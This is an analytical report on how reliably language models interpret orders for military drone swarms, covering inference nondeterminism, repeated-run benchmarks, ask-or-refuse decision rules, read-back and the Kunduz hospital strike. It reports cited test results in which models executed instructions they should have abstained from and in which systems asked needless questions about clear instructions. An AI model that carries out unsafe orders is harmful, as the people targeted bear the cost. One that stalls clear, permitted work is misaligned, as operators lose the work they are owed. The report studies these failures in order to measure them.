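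The record also can't prevent errors that occur before an order enters it. If the software transcribes "ford" wrongly, chooses the wrong ford or interprets "use" as "cross at", it will save the mistake as the order in force and send it to every drone. The record can't supply an amendment that never arrived, or stop an authorised commander from cancelling the wrong change. Copying the other fields exactly can preserve a detail that no longer makes sense. If the original order was to watch from the east bank because trees hid the drones there, "all else stands" would keep them on the east bank at the ford, where there may be no trees.

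## Why the same order can produce different actions

An operator who gives the sample order twice in the same words may get two different plans. The two drones might stay at the bridge while a third follows the truck, or they might leave the bridge to follow it themselves. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), which describes a system for directing groups of drones in ordinary language, warns that identical inputs may produce different swarm behaviour.

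Six participants who tested the robot planner described in *SHRIMP* (2026) reported that similar prompts produced different plans. One said that the same prompts had worked in the first trial and failed in the other two. Sometimes only the order of the steps changed, but this left the robot's joints in a position from which it could not finish. Variation also makes teamwork harder. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) notes that if the length of a plan changes from run to run, it is hard to predict when a robot will finish or need charging.

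Four things can differ between one attempt and the next:

| Source of variation | What differs | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random choice of each token | Temperature zero, or the same random seed |
| Computation | Rounding in the model's arithmetic | Adding numbers in a fixed order |
| Wording | The text of the order | Standard phrases |
| Model or sensor input | The software version or the camera picture | A fixed version, and saved pictures for tests |

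Only sampling and computation are nondeterminism in the strict sense, which is variation in the output when the input is the same.

### How a model chooses each token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens:

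probability of a token = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose the model has to record who should follow the white truck, and that each possible answer is a single token. With invented probabilities for T = 1, the formula gives:

| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two drones at the bridge | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Another drone | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Ask the operator | 2% | 10% | 19% |

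At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. This removes the randomness but also hides the model's uncertainty, because an answer with a probability of 51% appears as consistently as one with 99%. In the example, the model would send the bridge drones after the truck every time, even if the commander wanted them to stay.

Developers can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed, the starting number a program uses to generate its "random" draws. The same seed gives the same draws. But output can still vary with a fixed seed or at temperature zero, because the scores can change slightly between runs.

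### Rounding and server load

A computer stores most decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the result after each addition. The result can therefore depend on which numbers it adds first. In the standard arithmetic of most programming languages:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models often use number formats with far fewer digits, so their rounding errors are larger. Each score comes from a long series of additions, which the chip divides among many small processors.

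A server usually handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip groups the numbers it adds. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch holds a single request, the chip splits the sum between two processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so each processor adds the numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The user's request is the same in both cases, but the last digits of the result may differ.

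The difference rarely matters, because the leading token is usually well ahead. But if "bridge" scores 12.501 and "ford" scores 12.500, a change of 0.002 in either score could make the model write "ford". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the plan would be about the ford.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

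Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how many other requests it is receiving. The lab disputes the explanation many engineers had given, that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets the same result every time. A drone that runs its own model and handles one order at a time may therefore avoid most of this problem, but a headquarters server shared by many operators would not. The server's load would probably be highest during an attack, so tests run when it is quiet will miss the batch sizes that occur in use.

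Long outputs are more likely to diverge than short ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common. A short record of a drone mission might therefore be the same in most runs. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that they were especially sensitive to early rounding differences. It also found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors could change the response, so an investigator who replays an order on another machine may not reproduce the fault.

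### The cost of repeatable output

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 55 seconds, though an improved version took 42. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same approach for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. vLLM, a competing program, also has a mode that keeps results the same across batch sizes.

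The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. Gond and colleagues had a server process 11 requests at once, only one of which needed repeatable output. Turning on the repeatable mode slowed all of them, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, checks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that rounding might have changed. More than half of the requests had nothing to redo.

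Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch the same size by filling empty slots with dummy requests, and process each new prompt separately. Their system handled 15% to 324% more work than existing modes that give repeatable output. They do not claim that its output stays the same across different hardware, software versions or number formats.

Existing modes meant to make a model's output repeatable may also fail. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two settings each of vLLM's and SGLang's modes, comparing the raw scores bit by bit as they varied the batch size and shortcuts such as reusing stored work from an earlier request. With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four settings passed every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. A tiny difference in scores seldom changes the chosen token, so these failures do not show how often the same order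 would produce a different output. Qin and colleagues built a system that passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but they point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still give the wrong output.

### What repeated runs have found

Yeke and colleagues repeated part of RoboAbstention, their test of instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. They ran 100 of the tasks ten times on each of six models and recorded whether the model acted or abstained. Every model varied between runs, GPT-5.4 the least and Llama 4 Maverick the most. But GPT-5.4 had acted on 87% of the instructions in the main test, so much of its consistency probably came from repeating the same mistake.

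The repeated test does not show whether a model chose the same target each time. A model that acted in all ten runs may have picked the left bowl in five and the right bowl in the others. The language model that classified the answers added little variation, since it gave the same label all ten times for 48 of 50 sample answers. When Yeke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini at temperatures from 0 to 2, its answers varied slightly more at higher settings, but it abstained about as often. Lowering the temperature is therefore unlikely to stop a model from guessing.

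A test in a simulated civilian cockpit shows how an average can hide unreliability. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks on two types of light aircraft, and ran each task three times. A run succeeded if the model met every goal without breaking a safety rule. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded all three times |
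|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% |

The simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the differences between runs came from the models. They sometimes left out steps they had carried out in another run of the same task. However, they did not have the aircraft's emergency checklist, and might have been more consistent with it.

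If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 72.6% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 38% of them. It actually did so on 53.4%, which suggests that it handled some tasks reliably and failed mostly on others. A developer who knows which tasks those are can withhold them from the model, but the average alone does not identify them.

The military studies of repeated runs concern advice to leaders, not orders to drones. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times in each simulation. They scored each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated) and counted 0.25 or more as a difference in content.

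All five models exceeded that level on average. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and the second proposed $200 million for automated defence systems. At least three models were tested at a temperature of 0.2, and their answers varied less but still differed in content. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

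The problem persists in a newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed options in scenarios written by experts. They ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. In questions about escalating a crisis, a model made the same choice in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers also shuffled the options before each run, so some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options rather than from sampling.

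Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, so a more consistent model was not necessarily more cautious.

Both studies probably overstate how much a model's reading of a drone order would vary, because an open question about a crisis has many reasonable answers, while an order such as "screen the bridge" has only a few reasonable readings. Shrivastava and colleagues found that answers became more consistent when the prompt asked about a specific incident, and they suggest that the narrower question left fewer reasonable options.

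### Changed words, models and pictures

Two operators will rarely phrase an order identically, and a tired operator may not phrase it the same way twice. To isolate the effect of wording, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of their prompt with the same meaning and ran each once at temperature zero. The answers varied about as much as repeated answers to one prompt at temperature 0.2 (or less, for GPT-4), and clearly less than at temperature 1. The larger effects came from prompts that also changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role, although the researchers make a stronger claim about rewording in their summary.

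Rewording can matter more when a system barely manages a task. *Language2Drive* (2026) tested driving software in a simulator on pairs of alternative instructions, each worded in three ways. No system completed both instructions in a pair under all three wordings. One system, SimLingo, completed only 15 of 128 instructions under at least one wording, and its success depended on the wording for 9 of those 15 (60%). Wording affected a much smaller share of all 128 instructions because SimLingo failed the other 113 under every wording.

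Another system, LMDrive, completed 14 instructions under every wording but never completed both instructions in a pair. It may have driven much the same way whichever instruction it received. A test of rewording should therefore include orders with a different meaning, such as "screen the ford", to check that the action changes when it should.

Identical words can produce a different action if the supplier has updated the model. OpenAI's updates to Whisper reduced its invented text, but an update could also cause errors on orders that the model used to handle correctly. A unit that has tested one version needs to prevent automatic updates or repeat its tests after each update.

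The camera picture is also part of the input. If the white truck moves behind a tree between two attempts, the software may choose another truck even if the model involves no randomness. To find out why two attempts differed, an investigator needs the saved text, pictures, settings and software version from each. If replaying one attempt several times always gives the same plan, the difference probably came from the input or the version. If the replays vary, running them at temperature zero will show whether sampling was the cause. The replays should use the same hardware and a similar server load, or they may not reproduce a rounding problem.

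### Ten drones and one order

Variation has a further effect if each drone interprets the order for itself. Suppose that there are two bridges north of Santa Rosa and ten drones, and that each drone independently chooses the intended bridge with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all ten choose it is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

At least one drone therefore goes to the other bridge about two-thirds of the time. The group may leave a gap in the screen, or two drones may cross paths because each has planned around a different formation.

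If one model interprets the order and sends the result to all ten drones, they all go to the intended bridge 90% of the time and all go to the wrong one 10% of the time. On average, one drone in ten goes to the wrong place under either design, but separate interpretation usually misdirects one or two drones, while shared interpretation occasionally misdirects all ten. Separate errors might do less harm in a screen that can tolerate a gap. In a strike, sending ten drones to the wrong place could be far worse than sending one.

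The drones could also vote on their readings. If their errors were independent, at least six of the ten would be right about 99.8% of the time. But ten copies of the same model have the same training and receive the same words, so they are likely to share a misreading. A vote can remove much of the variation from sampling, but it can't correct an error the model makes every time, such as consistently misreading "screen".

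A shared interpretation also has to reach the drones in a form they cannot reinterpret. If tasks are sent in natural language, as in Scout AI's Fury, the drones could each interpret them differently. Sending the bridge's coordinates would prevent the drones from choosing different bridges, and storing the coordinates on board would keep them on the same target if jamming cut the link.

### What a test without failures shows

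Because a system can fail on an order that it handled correctly a minute earlier, one successful demonstration says little about its reliability. If the system misreads a share p of orders, the chance of getting through n independent runs without a misreading is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were higher than about 1%, a test of 300 runs would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound for other numbers of runs is:

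| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that succeeds three times in a row on one cockpit task could therefore still have a high failure rate on it. Even at a 1% failure rate, a mission with twenty orders would have an 18% chance of at least one misreading.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is no longer true if the system has been made to give the same plan every time for the same input. Running one order 300 times then provides no more information than running it once, and ten runs each of 30 different orders count as only 30 tests, with an upper bound of 9.5%. A tester of such a system needs 300 different orders of the kinds that operators will give. If the system can give different plans for the same order, the tester needs both different orders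 and repeated runs, because an order that fails one time in twenty will usually pass a single trial.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. It no longer holds if the operators have different accents, the server is busier or the supplier has changed the model. Three hundred successful runs with one white truck in view do not show what the drones will do when there are two.

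## When a system should ask, and what reading back catches

A system that produces the same plan every time can still be wrong. If "the white truck" fits two trucks, the software can pick one, ask the operator or refuse the task. A question can prevent a wrong choice but takes up the operator's time, and a refusal may leave both trucks unwatched. Better prompts made the models in RoboAbstention abstain far more often, but that test couldn't count needless questions.

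### The rule for asking

Suppose the software has a best guess and an answer from the operator would settle the matter. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average, so asking pays when:

(1 − p)L > c

With L = 100 and c = 5, the two sides are equal at p = 0.95. At p = 0.90, the expected loss from acting is 10, which is more than c, so the system should ask. At p = 0.97, the expected loss is 3, which is less than c, so the system should act.

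The right threshold therefore depends on the task. If the drone will only photograph the truck, L might be 10, and asking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.50. If the drone will fire on it, L might be 10,000, and asking is worthwhile until p passes 0.9995. Showing that the software is that reliable would take about 6,000 correct guesses in a row, by the same calculation as for tests without failures.

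An answer doesn't always settle the matter, because the operator may be looking at the wrong truck or may give an ambiguous reply such as "the one on the left". If the system would still be wrong 6% of the time after the reply, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 6 = 11, slightly more than the expected loss from acting at p = 0.90. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for robots that can execute, ask or refuse. Asking is best when the loss from the question plus the expected loss from the decision after the reply is less than the expected loss from the best choice without asking.

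### Confidence that matches accuracy

The rule depends on the true value of p, but the software has only an estimate. Estimates are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that guesses made at 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. If the system estimates p at 0.97 but is right only 80% of the time, it acts and loses 20 on average, when the loss from asking would have been 5.

A system needs more than calibrated confidence to decide when to ask for clarification. If it is right on 80% of orders and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the orders it should ask about from the rest.

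One way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Derner had models classify each instruction ten times. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, classified 199 household instructions as clear all ten times, but 38 of them (19%) were labeled unclear in the test. In two other robot settings, a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot, it gave the same answer all ten times for 42 instructions and was right on every one. A unit that measures its software's calibration on one kind of mission therefore can't assume that it holds on another.

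### Keeping every plausible reading

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a list of readings that probably includes the right one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe was its first use in planning robot actions from language. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next actions, adds "an option not listed here", and records the probability the model gives each of the five options.

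With invented numbers and a target of 90%, the method works as follows:

1. Collect examples whose correct option is known, here 99 of them.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer was unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 0.90 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.80.
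4. For a new order, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.
5. Act if only one option remains, and ask the operator to choose if there are more.

If the model gives the northern truck 0.55, the southern truck 0.30 and each other option less than 0.20, both trucks stay on the list and the system asks which one is meant. It acts without asking if the model gives the northern truck 0.85.

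The method guarantees that the list contains the right option for at least 90% of new orders, on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A model that often gives the correct option a low probability gets a lower cut-off in step 4, so more options stay on the list and the system asks more questions. In a kitchen test by Ren and colleagues, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, which favoured some option letters over others.

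The guarantee assumes that new orders come from the same mix of situations as the examples. A threshold based on orders from a training area may fail in a city, or against an enemy who sends out decoy trucks. The guarantee is also an average over all orders, so a system could meet a 90% target by being right on nearly all the easy orders and only half of the hard ones. The method also treats attacking the wrong truck as the same kind of error as following it.

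KnowNo needed frequent help to meet a modest target. In one test, a robot arm used partial information about a person's preferences to sort three toy food items. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A drone group that behaved this way would interrupt its commander on almost every mission and still fail on about one in four.

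Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly, that the robot describes the scene accurately, and that it can carry out the chosen action. If the detector has missed the second white truck, that truck can't appear on the list.

### Harder kitchen tasks

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, many of the instructions were short and the scenes simple. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *AmbiK*, from 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee into a ceramic mug in the clear task and just "a mug" in the ambiguous one, when the kitchen also has a glass mug. The robot should ask about personal preferences like this but use common sense to decide things like which appliance makes toast.

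Researchers tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models. The robot typically either never asked or always asked, whether or not the task was ambiguous. No method reached 20% on a measure of how well the list of options matched the objects that were really in doubt. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually identified the intended action more often than the conformal methods did.

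GPT models in particular gave nearly all the probability to one option, so the list usually had a single entry and the robot did not ask. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its original kitchen data with GPT-3.5, it performed about as well as before, which suggests that the new tasks were harder rather than that the method was set up badly. But they calibrated on only 100 examples, compared with 400 in the original work, and all four models are now old. The paper's text and results table are also inconsistent about how often the lists grew when a task became ambiguous, so that measure can't establish how well the methods distinguished the paired tasks.

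### Acting, asking or refusing

A system that can also refuse has to weigh more than one kind of mistake. Derner designed CATWAY, a program that checks each instruction before the robot acts. It estimates the chances that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) or unsafe (it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority). It then compares three actions using these costs:

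| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an order has a 90% chance of being clear, 6% of being ambiguous, 2% of being infeasible and 2% of being unsafe. Multiplying each penalty by its chance and adding the results gives 0.76 for executing, 0.96 for asking and 3.78 for refusing, so the robot executes the order. If the chance of "clear" falls to 87% and the chance of "unsafe" rises to 5%, the totals become 1.36 for executing and 0.99 for asking, so the robot asks.

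The costs reflect Derner's preferences rather than measured harm, and an armed force would choose its own. It could change them between missions without retraining anything, because the program estimates the chances separately.

CATWAY estimates the chances by combining ten classifications of the instruction with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. Derner fitted this calculation to 432 household instructions and used it unchanged in every test. The household test took its pairs of clear and ambiguous instructions from AmbiK. Other tests covered the factory cell, the delivery robot and a separate collection of instructions for moving around a home.

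Derner collected the answers in November 2026 from small versions of Claude, GPT and Gemma, each with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives the average cost per instruction over these six setups, so lower is better. The last column shows how many unsafe instructions the models executed at the first decision, out of 852.

| Method | Model calls | Household | Factory and delivery | Home navigation | Unsafe, executed |
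|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Conformal rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 4 |
| Plain prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 1 |

CATWAY refused 849 of the 852 unsafe cases immediately and asked about the other three. The 852 cases came from giving 142 instructions to each of six setups, so the true failure rate for any one setup could still be as high as 2.1%. The plain prompt let through only one unsafe instruction, so CATWAY's zero failures are weak evidence that it is safer.

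The evidence that CATWAY's decisions have lower overall costs is stronger, at least on household tasks. Outside those tasks, the conformal rule did about as well. The version of the rule tested there sorted instructions into the four conditions rather than choosing between possible actions, so its success does not contradict the rule's poor results on AmbiK. CATWAY also had significantly lower costs than the cost-stating prompt in only two of the six setups on each of the other tests. For a drone with little computing power, one model call may be preferable to eleven.

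No robot moved in these tests, even in simulation. The tests used scripted replies instead of a live operator, and Derner was the only person who checked the labels. A language model drafted many of the instructions, which could have favoured the tested model from the same family.

### Unnecessary questions

About 20% of the instructions in the household test were ambiguous, but CATWAY asked questions about 29% of all the instructions. It executed 72% of the clear instructions without asking, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. Some of this caution is deliberate, since the penalty in Derner's table is only 1 for a needless question and 20 for executing an unsafe instruction.

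Poor calibration can make the problem much worse. In two of the six setups, a version that relied only on the ten classifications never executed a clear instruction, even when the model classified it as clear all ten times. One of these setups used Gemma 4 without reasoning. The model's mistakes on household instructions had made its unanimous answers look unreliable, so in the factory and delivery tests the program asked about all 42 instructions that the model had correctly and unanimously classified as clear.

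Some systems learn from their training data to ask needless questions. Abrini and Chetouani (2026) note in *CLUE* that every conversation in one widely used collection contains at least one question. A model trained on this collection will always ask, even when the instruction is clear.

CLUE instead detects ambiguity from a vision-language model's attention, which is the weight the model gives each part of a picture as it processes an instruction. CLUE turns these weights into a 32-by-32 map. With two apples on a table, the instruction to detect "the apple" produces two bright spots on the map, and "the red apple" produces one. A small neural network, trained on about 4,000 pairs of pictures and instructions, then uses the map to classify the instruction as ambiguous or not.

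On 100 real photographs, each with one clear and one ambiguous instruction, CLUE recognised 87% of the ambiguous instructions. But only 68% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous, which means it also flagged about 41% of the clear ones. A variant that answered yes or no in words was more accurate, but its attention maps were too noisy to show where the ambiguity was. The main version's maps could help an operator by marking the two objects in question.

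The share of needless questions would be far higher if ambiguous orders were rare. Suppose 50 orders in 1,000 are ambiguous and CLUE performs as it did on the photographs. It would flag 44 of those 50 and about 390 of the 950 clear ones, so nine questions in ten would be needless. A supplier's accuracy figure from a test with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous orders is a poor guide to how often the system will interrupt its operator.

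Drone pictures would also be harder. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, each square of the map would cover 125 pixels, so two small trucks parked side by side could appear as one bright spot.

### What answers add

In *ONTOPLAN*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person answers a robot's questions. Their planner, which uses GPT-4o, keeps a database of every object and room in a simulated house. One of its ten ambiguous tasks was to bring "the book I was reading yesterday" to "my room", without saying which book or whose room.

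In one run, every question received the same automatic instruction to stop asking, make reasonable assumptions and continue. The system produced eight plans that the simulated robot could carry out, but only one achieved what the user wanted. When a person answered the questions, the robot could carry out all ten plans, and eight achieved the goal. The seven plans that missed the goal in the automatic run broke no rule and caused no error message, so a feasibility check would have passed them.

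The system also asked for clarification on nine of ten infeasible tasks, such as fetching a skateboard that was not in the house. On the tenth it made a plan for the wrong object or goal. Nam and colleagues make no statistical claim from sets of ten, and their planner had complete and correct information about the house. But the difference between one success and eight is large, and the answers caused it, since the tasks and the planner were the same.

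### Reading an order back

A system asks only when it detects a problem, but read-back also covers orders that seem clear to the receiver. The receiver repeats the order, and the sender compares it with what they meant and confirms or corrects it. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control, and soldiers do it with orders over the radio.

Read-back works well for catching errors that change the words of an order. If a drone operator hears "three" instead of "two", or misses the "not" in "do not cross", the commander can hear the mistake when the operator repeats the order.

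Read-back can remove only the errors that the sender notices:

errors that remain = errors before read-back × (1 − share noticed)

If the receiver gets 5% of orders wrong and the sender notices 80% of these errors, 1% of orders are still wrong after read-back. If the sender is busy and notices only 30%, 3.5% are still wrong. The share noticed also depends on the kind of error. It may be high for a missing "not" and is close to zero when both people use the same word for different things.

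The collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977 shows how a read-back can repeat an ambiguity instead of exposing it. The Dutch co-pilot read back the route his aircraft was to fly after departure and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller understood that the aircraft was waiting in position, replied "OK" and told the crew to stand by for take-off, but a simultaneous transmission interfered with the instruction to stand by. The Dutch aircraft was already accelerating towards the other 747, and 583 people died in the collision.

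### Repeating the words or showing the reading

A machine can read an order back by repeating the transcript or by showing what it will do. Repeating the transcript tests only the first stage, speech recognition. For the sample order, the two kinds of confirmation would expose different errors:

| Error | Repeating the words | Showing the planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript drops "not" | Visible | Visible if the screen shows when the drones may cross |
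| Wrong Santa Rosa | Hidden | Visible on a map |
| Two white trucks | Hidden | Visible if the picture marks both |
| "Screen" read as "hide" | Hidden | Visible if the plan shows smoke |
| 0600 read as Zulu, not local time | Hidden | Visible if the screen gives the time zone or a countdown |
| Commander has the wrong bridge in mind | Hidden | Hidden |

A useful read-back for the sample order would replace each vague phrase with the meaning the software chose: "Drones 1 and 2 will watch the road bridge at 2337 0651. Drone 3 will follow the truck marked on your screen. No drone will fly over the river before 0600 local time unless you report that the convoy has left." The commander could then object if drone 3 should have stayed behind, or if somebody else was supposed to report the convoy's departure.

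The confirmation should come from the same record that controls the drones. If a language model writes it separately, the model could describe the right bridge while the record contains the coordinates of another. Similarly, a pilot who reads back coordinates from a notepad confirms only that the notepad is right, and may still have typed them wrongly into the aircraft's computer. Ordinary code can avoid this by drawing the map and filling in the confirmation message directly from the stored coordinates and times.

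A map can also mislead. A marker on the correct bridge does not show which side of the river the drones will watch from, and a small map may make two nearby bridges look like one. The display has to change when the situation does, so the truck, for example, needs a second confirmation once a camera has found it.

None of the robot studies above tested either kind of read-back. An armed force could do so by planting errors, such as a wrong bridge or time zone, in an exercise and counting how many the operators catch with each kind.

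### Time pressure, lost links and habitual approval

The penalty for asking should include the delay. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds, the system has a 25% chance of losing sight of the truck in that time, and losing it carries a penalty of 40 points. The delay adds 10 points on average to the original penalty of 5, so with L = 100 the system should ask only when p is below 0.85. It may be able to avoid this trade-off by doing something reversible while it waits, such as keeping a camera on both trucks.

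If jamming cuts the link, the system can't ask. Under Derner's penalties, a robot that is unsure whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous should execute it only if the chance that it is clear exceeds 83%. Without the option of asking, executing has a lower expected penalty than refusing once that chance exceeds 33%. If the doubt is between clear and unsafe, the threshold falls from about 95% to 83%. A program that kept the same penalties would therefore act on weaker evidence whenever the enemy jammed it. Commanders should include separate penalties in the rules they set in advance for a lost link.

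People may also approve without checking. Needless questions and a single "confirm" button encourage this. Derner suggests tracking how often operators confirm an instruction unchanged after a question, because a rising share may mean that the system asks too much. The share would also rise if operators had stopped reading the questions, so telling the two causes apart would require planting errors to see whether operators catch them.

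Confirmation between people can also fail, as it did before the attack on the hospital at Kunduz. A question that requires a choice is harder to answer by habit than one that requires a yes. If there are two white trucks, "Follow the white truck?" repeats the ambiguity of the order, and an operator thinking of one truck will say yes while the drone follows the other. A picture with the trucks labelled A and B makes the operator look at both, as long as it also offers "neither".

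## Wrong targets in strikes directed by people

Trained people with coordinates and a radio link still sometimes attack the wrong place. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 another hit American and Afghan troops near Kandahar. In 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and in 2026 American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. According to official and press accounts, the weapons worked each time and hit where they were aimed.

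A strike directed by people can hit the wrong target because the information about the target is wrong, because one person sends another the wrong coordinates or description, or because the receiver misinterprets the message. The checks that should catch the error must also fail. Software that interpreted every order perfectly would prevent only the errors of interpretation.

### The hospital at Kunduz

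The Kunduz strike is the closest of the four to the two-white-trucks problem, because the crew's description of the target fitted two buildings. Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners. The Afghan troops wanted it to attack a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres from a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, which sets out the findings of a military inquiry in which investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses, concludes that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew the crew was firing on a hospital.

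The crew received correct coordinates for the Taliban-controlled building. But it believed someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, so it had moved several miles farther out than usual, where the targeting system was less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates, the sensor pointed to an open field. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, gave reporters this explanation in November 2015.

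An empty field was clearly not the target, so the crew looked nearby for a building that fitted the Afghan troops' description. The hospital was the closest large building, and it generally matched.

One crew member questioned the gap between the field and the hospital and entered the coordinates again. This time the sensor pointed to the correct building. The crew now had two possible targets and asked the ground force for more detail. After talking with the ground commander and the controller who directed the aircraft by radio, the crew turned its weapons back to the hospital.

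That discussion could not settle the question because neither the commander nor the controller could see either building, and the description fitted both. The coordinates would have distinguished the two buildings, but according to Campbell, the crew was by then relying on the description. The controller could have asked the crew to read out the coordinates of the building on its screen. Comparing them with the ones he had sent would probably have revealed the error, since the buildings were about 400 metres apart.

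Other checks failed too. MSF had given the hospital's correct coordinates to several American officials, who had entered them on the military's No Strike List. The crew did not have ready access to the list during the attack. Campbell said the aircraft had taken off early, without the usual briefing, and that a fault had cut off its electronic messages. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to its headquarters. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's, a comparison that ordinary code could have made in less than a second.

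The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling American officials at about 2:19, and the attack stopped at about 2:38. At first, the people relaying these calls did not know who was firing on the hospital. The staff were reporting an attack on a hospital, while the crew was reporting an attack on a Taliban building. Somebody had to work out that both reports referred to the same place before anyone could order the crew to stop, which took about 19 minutes.

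The inquiry counted at least 30 deaths and 37 injuries, and U.S. Central Command notes that MSF later raised the death count to 42.

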